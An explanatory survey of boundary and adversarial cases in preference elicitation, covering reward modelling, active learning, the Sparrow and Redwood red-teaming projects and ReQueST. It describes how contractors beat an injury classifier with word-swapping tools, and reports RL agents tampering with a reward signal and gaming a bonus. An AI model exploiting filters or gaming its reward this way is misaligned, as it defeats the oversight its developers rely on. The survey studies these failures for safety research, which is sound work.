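# Generating Boundary and Adversarial Edge Cases for Human Preference Elicitation

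## What a boundary case is and why ordinary examples miss it

Preference elicitation means collecting people's judgements about how an AI system should behave. Developers of large language models rely on it because nobody can write down everything that makes a response helpful or safe, but most people can say which of two responses they prefer. People give these judgements as labels ("this breaks the rule"), rankings, ratings or free text, and developers train models on them.

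What a developer learns this way depends on which situations the raters see. Ordinary traffic is the easiest to collect, but in most of it the right behaviour is not in doubt, as when someone wants a recipe or a working spreadsheet formula. A developer can instead look for hard cases, which include boundary cases and adversarial cases. A policy is the written or intended rules for how the system should behave. Boundary cases are situations close to the point where the verdict under that policy changes, or where the policy gives no clear verdict. Adversarial cases are situations that somebody sought out because a system handles them wrongly, and they need not lie at a boundary. For example, a chatbot might give burglary advice when the request is written in rhyme, even though it clearly should not.

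### From judgements to a trained model

Preference data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard way to train a model on these pairs. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final output layer with a new one that outputs a single number, the score for a response. The developer then trains this reward model until its scores fit the raters' choices, which requires a rule connecting scores to choices.

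That rule is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952; *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still adopts it as the standard in this field. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising −log σ(r(w) − r(l)) over all pairs, with w the preferred response and l the rejected one. Only gaps count. Add five points to every response to a prompt and no probability moves.

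Once the reward model is ready, the developer uses it for reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that moves far from it can exploit flaws in the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best solution to the penalised problem ties a response's score to a ratio: how probable the trained model makes the response, π, against how probable the starting model made it, π₀. They put that ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the score and obtained a loss for a single pair:

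loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one, with less effect as the gap between them widens. The constant β is the same one that set the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that the weight of each pair is σ(implied score of l − implied score of w). This is 0.5 for a tie, 0.02 for a pair that the trained model already orders correctly by a margin of 4, and 0.98 for a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin. Easy pairs therefore soon contribute almost nothing, and the pairs that the trained model still gets wrong dominate. A rater's mistake on an easy pair gets the same weight as a correctly labeled hard case.

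### Four ways a case can be hard

"Hard" covers several situations that call for different remedies. Take a neighbourhood message board with an automatic filter and the rule "no advertising".

Suppose someone posts an advert, written in Welsh, for piano lessons. The filter's training data contained almost no Welsh, so its prediction is near 50%, although any Welsh speaker would immediately recognise the post as an advert. This is model uncertainty, which more labels would remove. A developer can look for it without asking anyone, for instance by training several models on the same data and selecting the posts on which they disagree.

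Suppose a resident posts that her daughter has started babysitting. Half the neighbours read the post as an advert and half as family news, and polling another hundred doesn't change the split. Finding this kind of rater disagreement requires several people to judge the same post, because a single label per post hides it.

The problem may also lie in the rules. Suppose the board has a further rule, "charity appeals are welcome", and a parent posts an offer of raffle tickets for the school roof. Both rules apply, but one allows the post and the other forbids it. To fix the rules, somebody has to apply them to many situations and notice where they conflict or don't cover a case, which asking people what they would like does not do. Even a clear rule can fail to settle a case when the post leaves out a fact needed to apply it.

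Finally, a plumber writes "pl.umb.er, ch3ap rates" and the filter lets it through. Every neighbour would call this an advert and the rule clearly covers it, so the post is nowhere near a boundary of the policy. The filter has failed, and the way to find more such failures is to attack it. Of the four posts, this is the clearest adversarial case.

One post can be hard in several of these ways, and a search method aimed at one kind may find another by accident. But the methods are not interchangeable. If a developer assumes the filter only needs more data and sends the babysitting post to one more rater, the developer gets a confident label for a question that has no settled answer.

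Ordinary datasets and scoring methods tend to hide boundary cases. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names conflicting objectives, disagreement among legitimate stakeholders and missing information as signals of an edge case, and argues that current practice suppresses all three. Benchmarks average over people and situations, so a high mean hides failures on a small contested set. Dataset builders treat disagreement among raters as noise and filter out the examples that show it. Graders mark a model down as evasive when it asks for the missing fact. To illustrate the problem, the paper tested four models on 91 synthetic prompts, and only 13.7% of the 364 responses met its criteria for handling the difficulty. The prompt set is small and was designed to expose this gap, so the figure doesn't show how often such cases arise in use. The argument about filtering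 is stronger because, however common these cases are, a dataset stripped of low-agreement examples cannot show where people disagree.

### A threshold among 1,000 positions

A toy problem shows a simpler reason why ordinary examples miss the boundary. In it, 1,000 posts are ranked from least to most commercial, and the policy removes every post from position 521 onward. The developer does not know where this threshold is and has to find it by asking.

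In halving, the first question is about position 500. If the answer is "stays", the threshold lies above 500, and 500 candidates remain. The next question is about position 750, and an answer of "goes" leaves 250. Ten error-free answers reduce 1,000 candidates to one. This is the simplest form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which example gets the next label.

Random sampling finds the exact threshold only once it has drawn both positions 520 and 521, which takes about 670 labels on average, or 1,500 if the same post can be drawn more than once. After 100 random labels, the threshold still lies within a stretch of about 20 unlabelled positions, and nearly all the labels are for posts whose verdict anyone could have predicted. More generally, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows as ln(1/ε) with halving and as 1/ε with random sampling (Balcan, Beygelzimer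 and Langford, 2006, *Agnostic Active Learning*).

Now suppose that raters sometimes make mistakes, and that the chance a rater calls a post an advert follows a logistic curve centred on the threshold, σ((position − 520.5)/20). Raters are right 99% of the time at position 625, 74% at position 500, 64% at position 532 and 51% at position 520. If every answer is right, the halving procedure asks about positions 500, 750, 625, 563, 532, 516, 524, 520, 522 and 521. Raters are close to guessing at most of these positions, and the chance that all ten answers are right is less than 2%.

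The procedure also cannot recover from a wrong answer. At position 500 there is a 26% chance that the rater says "goes". If that happens, the procedure rules out every position above 500, including the true one, and never tests them again. The closest it can then finish is 500, which is 21 positions below the true one.

In this version the damage is modest because the mistakes cluster near the threshold, where each shifts the result by only a few positions. A tired rater who slips at position 750 does far more harm, because the search then ends somewhere above 750. Balcan and colleagues argue more generally that a small amount of badly placed noise is enough to ruin halving, and that most active learning is "noise seeking" because its design leads it to select the examples whose labels are least reliable.

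Asking several raters about each post and taking the majority becomes impractical where raters are almost evenly split. At position 500, about ten answers make the majority right 95% of the time, but at position 520 it takes around 17,000. That many answers are unnecessary under the easier goal that Gretta and Price (2023) set in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, which is to find some position where the split is within a chosen margin of even. With n positions and a margin of m, the number of labels needed grows as log n divided by m². For 1,000 positions and a margin of ten percentage points, which on the message board means landing within 8 positions of the threshold, the main term of their formula comes to about 340 labels.

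Another fix is to let raters say that they cannot tell. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, studied labellers who abstain more often as a case gets closer to the boundary. Their procedure repeatedly queries three points inside the current interval and shrinks the interval only when the difference between the points is statistically significant. If abstentions rise steeply enough near the threshold, they alone can locate it, and the number of queries needed no longer depends on how noisy the yes-or-no answers are. The proof assumes idealised labellers, but it is still a reason to avoid interfaces that force a choice, because they discard the response that best marks the boundary.

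Repeated labelling also cannot correct a gap between where raters draw the line and where the rule's writers meant it to fall. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2015) defines the threshold as the point where labels split evenly, which is the usual definition once labels are random. When people do the labelling, that point depends on the raters. If the residents who wrote the rule meant the line to fall at position 560 and the raters on average draw it at 521, more labels will give an increasingly precise estimate of 521.

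### Why near-ties look informative

The Bradley–Terry formula also gives a reason to favour comparisons near the boundary. Statisticians measure the information in an observation (Fisher information) by how sharply it narrows the plausible values of an unknown quantity, which here is the score gap between two responses. The second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to that gap is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. This value is the same whichever response the rater picks, so the information in one comparison is p(1 − p), as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) derives.

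This value peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, then falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A developer therefore needs nearly three comparisons at p = 0.9, or about 25 at p = 0.99, to learn as much about the gap as from one near-tie. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) draws an analogy to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's strength.

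The same quantity shows how much choosing cases still helps on the message board when raters are noisy. If the developer knows the shape of the raters' curve but not its position, a label right at the threshold carries 12.5 times as much information as a label at a random position. That still saves labels, but far less than the drop from 670 labels to 10. The advantage can also disappear entirely if too many cases have labels close to a coin toss. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) restates a known result that, without some limit on the share of such cases, no active method can beat random sampling in general.

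Many selection schemes use a shortened form of the argument. Active learning ranks candidate questions by a score called an acquisition function. A common choice, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls uncertainty sampling, ranks pairs by how close the reward model's prediction is to 50%. Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both give the full formula, which multiplies p(1 − p) by a term for how much the two responses differ in the features that the reward model uses. Without that term, two responses that differ only by a comma would rank highly because the prediction is near 50%, even though comparing them teaches almost nothing.

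Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with three open language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Rules that weighed both factors ranked responses more accurately, and more consistently across runs, than picking the pairs nearest 50%. The study used existing reward models in place of human raters, so it provides little evidence about people who hesitate or contradict themselves. In simulated ranking tasks by Jayasinghe and colleagues, a rule that favours the most uncertain pairs did best at low to moderate noise but lost its lead at the highest noise levels.

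The argument for using boundary cases relies on assumptions that are weakest for those cases. One assumption is that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so that every response has a single score and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss. Suppose half the raters always prefer response A and the other half always prefer response B. The pair then has p = 0.5 and counts as maximally informative, but the fitted scores are equal even though no rater considers the responses equally good.

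The other assumption is that raters are equally careful on hard and easy pairs and unaffected by what they saw before. Liu and colleagues describe models that relax the assumption of equal care by multiplying the score gap by a reliability factor for each rater. The information in a comparison then becomes the square of that factor times p(1 − p). If raters are only 60% as reliable on near-ties as on clear pairs, a near-tie yields 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, the same as a clear pair on which they agree nine times in ten. Below 60%, the clear pair yields more information.

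The formula also requires the true probability p, which the developer does not have, so selection uses the reward model's own estimate. A pair that the reward model confidently gets wrong has an estimated p near 0 or 1 and never reaches a rater. Jayasinghe and colleagues address this in their convergence proof by requiring that every pair keep some share of the comparisons, which their procedure ensures by mixing in random pairs.

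Even if the assumptions hold, p(1 − p) measures only how precisely labels pin down scores. A developer cares about behaviour over the deployment distribution, the mix of situations that the system meets in use, and the chosen cases are a skewed sample of it. Balcan and colleagues point out that when no rule available to the learner fits every case, a rule that does badly on the queried cases may be the best one for the whole mix. A filter trained only on contested posts could learn to ignore prices, since babysitting news, raffle appeals and real adverts all mention them, and then let through even the most obvious advert. *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, corrects for the skew by reweighting the labels, but reweighting cannot restore ordinary cases that nobody labelled. The case for edge cases therefore depends on whether labels gathered at the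 boundary teach the right behaviour there and how much they worsen it elsewhere, neither of which the formula measures.

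## People paid to find rule-breaking cases: Sparrow and the injury classifier

Serious failures are rare in ordinary use, so some developers pay people to provoke them, a practice known as red teaming. Two experiments from 2022 used it to build training data. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked participants to get Sparrow, its chatbot, to break one of a list of rules. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked contractors to get text past a filter that had only one rule. The models are long out of date, but the projects are still relevant because both had to decide what an adversary should aim at, and Redwood also recorded what happened when people disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

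### Sparrow and its rules

Sparrow was a proof of concept that answered questions and searched the web when evidence would help. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), its training used people's judgements about which answers they liked and about whether an answer broke a rule.

To learn what people liked, DeepMind showed participants several answers to the same question and asked them to pick the best. Some answers came with evidence from the web and others did not, so the reward model trained on these choices (the preference model) also learned when an answer needed evidence.

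DeepMind split Sparrow's safety policy into short rules and asked about each one separately, rather than asking whether a reply was acceptable overall. Some rules told Sparrow not to make threats, insult people or claim to be human, for example. Others covered potentially harmful advice. DeepMind based the rules on existing work on language harms and on consultation with experts, and called them preliminary.

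A participant received one rule and tried to make the chatbot break it in conversation. These dialogues, labelled by whether the chatbot had broken the rule, trained a second model, the rule model. It takes a rule and a dialogue and estimates whether the dialogue violates the rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can cover the whole list of rules.

During reinforcement learning, the preference model and the rule model both scored Sparrow's answers. Participants then talked to the updated chatbot, some naturally and some adversarially, and DeepMind added the new dialogues to the dataset. Repeating this process matters because a trick that worked on an earlier version tends to stop working once the chatbot has learned from it, so participants have to find another.

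After training, participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule 8% of the time. The dialogue model DeepMind started from broke rules about three times as often. A chatbot that refused every request would have done better than either, so the violation rate means little without some measure of usefulness. Participants preferred Sparrow to the baseline models and judged that it gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence to 78% of factual questions, which rules out blanket refusal. The rule training may still have made its answers worse in other ways, if raters liked the evidence enough to outweigh the loss.

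The 8% figure is the rate at which Sparrow broke a rule under attack, so it doesn't estimate how often Sparrow would break one in use. If one conversation in a thousand contained an attack like these, the attacks would produce about 8 violations per 100,000 conversations. More skilled or patient adversaries would also have produced a higher figure from the same chatbot.

### A filter with one rule

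Redwood chose a deliberately simple rule to test how close to zero adversarial training could push a failure rate. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scores how likely each new sentence is to describe an injury, and the system discards any sentence that scores too high. The failure that mattered was the classifier letting an injury through.

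Contractors were told to count a sentence as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury mentioned earlier was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to have started by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or cut. Illness and death counted too. Everyone on the project also received a document with clarifications and worked examples.

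Redwood first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt and its continuation, and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand while a web page showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it described an injury and it scored below 0.05. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and Redwood kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.

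In the third round, contractors had a tool for rewriting injurious snippets. It highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score, and clicking any word brought up plausible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score. One recorded session began with a snippet in which a character expects to search a building containing a hundred bodies, which the classifier scored at 0.67. After 23 minutes of swaps and manual edits, the score was 0.002, but the sentence was barely grammatical and it was much less clear that it described an injury.

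### How Redwood settled borderline labels

Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". Before starting, they had to match the staff's answers on ten test snippets, and staff later audited a sample of their work. Only 11% of the training snippets received more than one label. When labels conflicted, a staff member's answer took precedence if there was one, and otherwise the most common answer was used. Ties went to the answer closer to injury, with "Yes" ahead of "Unsure" and "Unsure" ahead of "No". The classifier was then trained with every "Unsure" counted as an injury.

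That is a sensible choice for a safety filter, but it also changes the policy. The written definition is based on the most natural reading of a snippet, while the training labels are based on whether an injury is a serious possibility. The difference doesn't affect most snippets, but it determines the label in boundary cases. Counting "Unsure" as an injury also hides which snippets left a labeller undecided.

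Two people labelled each snippet in the test data, and a more trusted auditor settled any disagreement. The two disagreed on 0.39% of the snippets drawn at random from the stories and on 10.2% of the adversarial ones, about 26 times as often. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labellers, the test had no "Unsure" button, so they had to make a choice on every snippet. Ziegler and colleagues report that many fairly borderline adversarial snippets were labelled "Yes" as a result.

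Attackers and labellers also disagreed about which snippets were injurious. In the manual round, contractors could submit only snippets they believed contained an injury, but labellers marked just 46% of the resulting training snippets as injurious. Some attackers may have understood the rule more broadly than the labellers did. Others may have edited a snippet until its score fell without noticing that they had removed the injury. Redwood therefore needed independent labels to confirm that an attack had succeeded, because without them it would have trained the classifier on the attackers' judgments.

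### What adversarial training changed

Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers, adding the data from one more round of attacks each time. They kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by removing a random story snippet for every adversarial one they added. They then tested all four on 100,033 new snippets, drawn without any attempt to find injuries, of which 2,447 were injurious.

| Training data | Snippets in this source | Share labelled injurious | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected |
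|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 166,210 | 10% | 2 | 25.5% |
| + manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% | 3 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | 2 | 24.5% |

The attacks made almost no difference on ordinary inputs. The classifiers missed too few injuries for an improvement or a modest decline to be detectable. False alarms are a better guide because there were tens of thousands, and the final classifier raised slightly fewer than the baseline.

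This result is encouraging for using adversarial cases, but it covers only one mixture of training data. The three rounds together supplied 18,910 snippets, or 11% of the final training set, and the rest came from stories. A classifier trained mostly on attacks might have behaved differently on ordinary text.

All four classifiers also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, because Redwood set the cut-off at a score of roughly 0.002. This did little harm in this task, because the language model writes another sentence each time the classifier rejects one, up to 100 times. In blind comparisons, people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The same setting would be much harder to defend in a chatbot, where the rejected text may be the only useful answer to a question.

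Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the baseline classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 31 to 67). Using the tool therefore offset a large part of the gain from adversarial training.

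The failures also seemed to become milder, based on one researcher's blind ratings of ten snippets per classifier. The worst snippet for the baseline revealed that a character had only one hand left, while the worst for the final classifier was a scene in the afterlife implying that somebody's father had died earlier. Forty snippets and one rater are weak evidence, but the ratings fit the contractors' shift towards ambiguous cases as the classifier improved.

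That drift makes the doubling in time harder to interpret. The extra minutes may partly reflect a classifier that had learned to recognise injuries, and partly contractors who had run out of obvious injuries and were searching the boundary for snippets that a labeller would still count as injuries. The final classifier still had serious failures. After about an hour with the tool, one of Redwood's own researchers got it to accept a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies. The contractors had mostly found indirect injuries, so the failures they missed reflect their search habits as much as the classifier.

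Redwood later lowered its assessment of the project. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, from September 2022, describes the original aim as a system that never produced an injurious completion, as far as its makers could tell, which the project did not achieve. In a note added to its first announcement and reproduced in BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training [Redwood Research Report]*, Redwood called the announcement's tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results".

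### What a rule gives an adversary to aim at

The main argument for assigning adversaries a specific rule is coverage. Suppose a chatbot claims to be human in one ordinary conversation out of 2,000. A developer who wants 100 examples would have to read about 200,000 conversations. If participants target that rule and succeed a quarter of the time, as they did against DeepMind's original model, about 400 conversations are enough. The developer can also assign the same number of participants to every rule. Adversaries who choose their own rule will probably concentrate on the easiest one to break and leave the others almost untested.

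From Redwood's measurements, Ziegler and colleagues estimate that the baseline system let through about 3 injurious completions per 100,000. At that rate, a person reading one completion every ten seconds would need about 90 hours to find one, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor using the tool.

Judging replies against a single rule also makes the ratings easier to use. If a rater only prefers one reply to another, the developer has to guess whether the problem was an insult, a false claim or a dull answer. A label for a specific rule reduces this guesswork. If the developer later rewrites that rule, the labels for the other rules remain valid.

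The first drawback is that participants don't look for problems that no rule covers. VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* quotes an outside commentator who objected that Sparrow's hand-written rules may hold in most cases and still miss "rarer and perhaps sensitive situations". The article also quotes Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind describing a long-term goal of many more rules, probably arranged in a hierarchy with detail beneath a few general ones. More rules would close some gaps, but they would also create more pairs of rules that can conflict. A participant told to break one rule has no reason to look for a conversation in which obeying it means breaking another, as in the case of the raffle tickets on the message board.

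Targeted attacks also produce odd text, because an attacker may spend twenty minutes swapping words until a score falls. Chatbot users rarely do this, and a model trained on the results could learn to associate danger with strange phrasing. Redwood's results on ordinary stories suggest that this did not happen when adversarial examples made up 11% of the training data. Adversarial snippets were also several times more likely than ordinary ones to be labeled injurious, so using them without reweighting would greatly overestimate how common injuries are.

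Adversaries who see a model's score may also collect examples that exploit that model's quirks and may be useless for training a different one. Ziegler and colleagues partly tested this by running each classifier on the attacks aimed at the others. Later classifiers resisted the attacks on earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that they exploited weaknesses present from the start rather than new ones created by adversarial training. But all four classifiers began as the same pretrained model and shared most of their training data, so they were likely to share blind spots. A randomised study of adversarial question writing gives stronger evidence on whether such examples help in new settings, though for a different task.

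### Who writes the attacks now

Redwood tried to use a language model as the attacker in 2022 but gave up. To reward an adversary automatically, a program must tell real failures from harmless sentences, and the best automatic judge of injuries was the classifier under attack. A language model that judged injuries better could have replaced that classifier. Redwood instead rewarded the adversary for snippets on which two classifiers trained on different data disagreed. Many of these were harmless sentences that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and the adversary's output had little variety.

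By 2025 developers were using people and models together to produce adversarial prompts. Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) describes collecting them from people who talk to the model and from other models that probe it, aiming to cover each of Google's safety policies. Preference training uses these prompts much as it uses ordinary ones, except that a language model gives responses a second score based on a written rubric.

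Anthropic had models do more of the writing in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and is closer to Redwood's project than to preference training. Language models generated both harmful and harmless training examples from a written list of what the filter should block and allow. People then attacked the finished system.

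Both arrangements keep Sparrow's rule-by-rule search but need far fewer hours of human writing. They also shift the problem Redwood had with its labels to the language model that applies the rubric. A developer can revise a rule by editing a document, without collecting new judgements, but the verdict on a boundary case now depends on how the model applies the rule. If its verdicts differ from the ones people would give, more attacks of the same kind will not reveal the difference, because the same model's verdicts determine which attacks count as successful.

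## Searching for behaviour a reward model is unsure about: ReQueST

Sparrow's participants and Redwood's contractors could provoke failures safely because the failures were only text. A car or robot would have to crash before a rater could label the crash. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed showing people simulated behaviour instead. Its method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), trains agents, systems that choose a sequence of actions such as steering commands. ReQueST uses an optimiser where Sparrow used human adversaries. It builds each question from scratch, whereas methods that select uncertain preference pairs can only choose among existing responses.

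### How ReQueST builds a question

The developer first records trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from random actions or from people acting safely, then trains a generative model on them. One part of the model generates plausible starting states, and the other, the dynamics model, predicts which state follows when the agent takes a given action. Together they form a learned simulator. Nobody has yet labelled which states are good or dangerous.

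The optimiser then scores a simulated trajectory with an acquisition function and calculates which small changes would raise the score. Many such changes produce a short episode that may never have happened in reality. The user labels each step with a reward. Those labels train an ensemble of reward models, which the optimiser then uses to build the next episode.

The developer deploys an agent only once the user is satisfied with the reward model, so the agent doesn't have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. The agent uses model predictive control, in which it simulates many action sequences, carries out the start of the one the reward model scores highest, and then plans again.

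*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes the four acquisition functions and what each produced in a car-racing game.

| What the optimiser maximises | What it is meant to find | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Behaviour whose label would be most informative | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
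| Predicted reward | Bad behaviour that wrongly scores well | Followed the road round a bend |
| Predicted reward with its sign reversed | Unsafe behaviour | Left the road as quickly as possible |
| Novelty | Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | Stayed still |

These clips come from a reward model that had finished training, so the high-reward clip shows good driving. Earlier in training, the same search can find behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake. The disagreement search ended at a boundary case, the edge of the road.

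ReQueST needs several acquisition functions because each misses some errors. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap, and all the labels so far come from near the goal. Five reward models trained on those labels might all give the trap a score of 0.9. The disagreement search would overlook the trap because the models agree, but the high-reward search would target it, and the user's label would then expose the mistake. If all five gave the trap a middling score instead, only the novelty search would be likely to find it. The low-reward search is useful because an agent avoids whatever it expects to score badly, so its ordinary behaviour supplies few examples for checking those low scores. Leike and Reddy found that each function's usefulness depended on the task and on how much data they had already collected.

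### Realism against information

An optimiser can exploit errors in the simulator as well as errors in the reward model. ReQueST therefore adds a realism term to the acquisition function and maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is the trajectory, J(τ) is its acquisition score and p(τ) is how probable the generative model considers its starting state and each step that follows. The constant λ sets the price of implausibility. A trajectory that is 10,000 times less probable than another pays an extra penalty of 9.2λ, so at λ = 1 its acquisition score has to be more than 9.2 points higher for the optimiser to prefer it.

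At λ = 0 there is no penalty, so the optimiser can place a car anywhere or make it jump across the track between two frames. Such a question may still be very informative if the user can tell what it shows. But an ensemble may disagree most about images that don't look like anything, and the user can only guess how to label those.

At a very high λ, the optimiser keeps to events that are likely under the generative model. People can judge these more easily, but a hazard far from the usual starting positions may never appear in a short episode. If the recordings contain only careful driving, the generative model may also be poor at predicting what happens off the road. Leike and Reddy found that the best value of λ differed between tasks.

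### Results with simulated users

The clearest demonstration was a two-dimensional navigation task with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The agent started at the lower left in training and at the upper right in the test. A program with access to the true rewards supplied every label. The baselines, adapted from earlier work, collected labels for random trajectories or for trajectories with high predicted reward. Methods that collect data by running the agent soon reach the goal in training, and are then unlikely to explore as far as the trap.

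As the number of queries grew, ReQueST's crash rate in the test fell from about 90% to almost zero, and its success rate fluctuated between roughly 60% and 80%. The baselines kept crashing in 70% to 90% of tests and almost never reached the goal. In at least a fifth of tests, ReQueST's agent neither crashed nor succeeded, so it learned to avoid the trap more reliably than it learned the task.

The setup favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues gave the system the exact dynamics rather than a learned model, each query was a single step, and λ was zero. The optimiser could therefore place the agent inside the trap and query that state directly. The result shows the value of querying states the agent hasn't visited, but not that a learned simulator can depict them. The change of starting corner also mattered. Reddy and colleagues found that ReQueST did no better than the baselines without a shift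 between training and test conditions, as one would expect if ordinary behaviour already covers the situations the agent will meet in deployment.

Car racing was a harder test of the full method because the simulator had to learn to predict images. ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700 while the baselines stayed below 1,000. A program again supplied the labels. The simulator had also learned from random driving, which could include the unsafe states that ReQueST is supposed to let people judge before an agent enters them.

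### A test with human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected all their data from people. Their agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off. In another, the distance between two red blocks encoded the reward signal, and touching either block counted as tampering.

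Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas while trying to avoid the hazards, and their recordings trained the simulator. To provide feedback, a contractor spent eight hours judging 500 clips generated from random actions and another two hours judging 200 optimised clips, half built for high predicted reward and half for low. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The experiment didn't use the disagreement or novelty searches.

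In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true rewards, ate all three but fell more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by contractors recording trajectories.

ReQueST's advantage was larger in the version with blocks. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it barely attempted the task. ReQueST learned from the contractors' curves instead of the signal from the blocks, and it was the only method that could do the task.

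These results support the procedure as a whole, but they don't show how much the optimised clips contributed, because none of the comparisons left them out. Performance levelled off after about 250 of the 700 curves. Rahtz and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the simulator's blurry predictions, which more feedback would not have fixed.

### Can people judge what hasn't happened?

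The strongest evidence that they can comes from a variation in which Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the simulator on the rest, and collected new feedback. The agent was about as safe in the test as before, so the simulator didn't need recordings of falls.

This is probably because danger in this arena gives some warning. Contractors had instructions to draw the lowest possible score as soon as the agent got close to the edge, and a careful explorer can record views from near an edge without falling off it. Other hazards give no warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where everything is fine until the grip opens. They suggest training the simulator on plastic cups, in the hope that what it learns carries over to porcelain ones. That wouldn't help with forms of tampering that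 people can't recognise even when they see them.

Image quality was a more immediate problem. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. If a clip was too blurry to follow, contractors had to draw a score of zero, the same score as for an agent looking at a blank wall. The reward model therefore learned to treat unreadable predictions as harmless. Redwood did the opposite and counted every "Unsure" as an injury. Redwood's choice is easier to defend for a method meant to find danger in advance, although too many false alarms could lead an agent to stay still.

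The contractors also weren't expressing their own preferences. Their instructions specified a score of 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one and −10 for an agent near the edge, and each clip covered less than a second of simulated time. This shows that people can estimate a known quantity from imagined video, but it provides little evidence about whether they would judge a socially or morally difficult scene in a simulator as they would in life. Rahtz and colleagues didn't compare judgements of imagined footage with judgements of real footage, so the size of any difference is unknown even for apples.

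Optimised questions also made the reward model harder to check. Its error on held-out clips poorly predicted how well the agent performed. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this partly to coverage, since the generated clips didn't necessarily represent the states that the agent would visit in deployment. They ended up choosing the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" arena. A developer with a dangerous machine couldn't do that, and ReQueST is meant to avoid the need for it.

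The search missed one exploit. The contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, so the developers added a bonus for eating it, triggered when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent learned to trigger the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for high-reward clips optimised only the reward model's predictions, so it could not look for behaviour that exploited the bonus.

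### Newer ways to build questions

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) criticises ReQueST's optimisation as slow and says it keeps the user involved for a long time. In the paper's method, DROPJ, a user drives in the learned simulator for a few minutes and can safely visit dangerous states. The software then takes pairs of segments from these drives, and the user says which segment in each pair is better and why.

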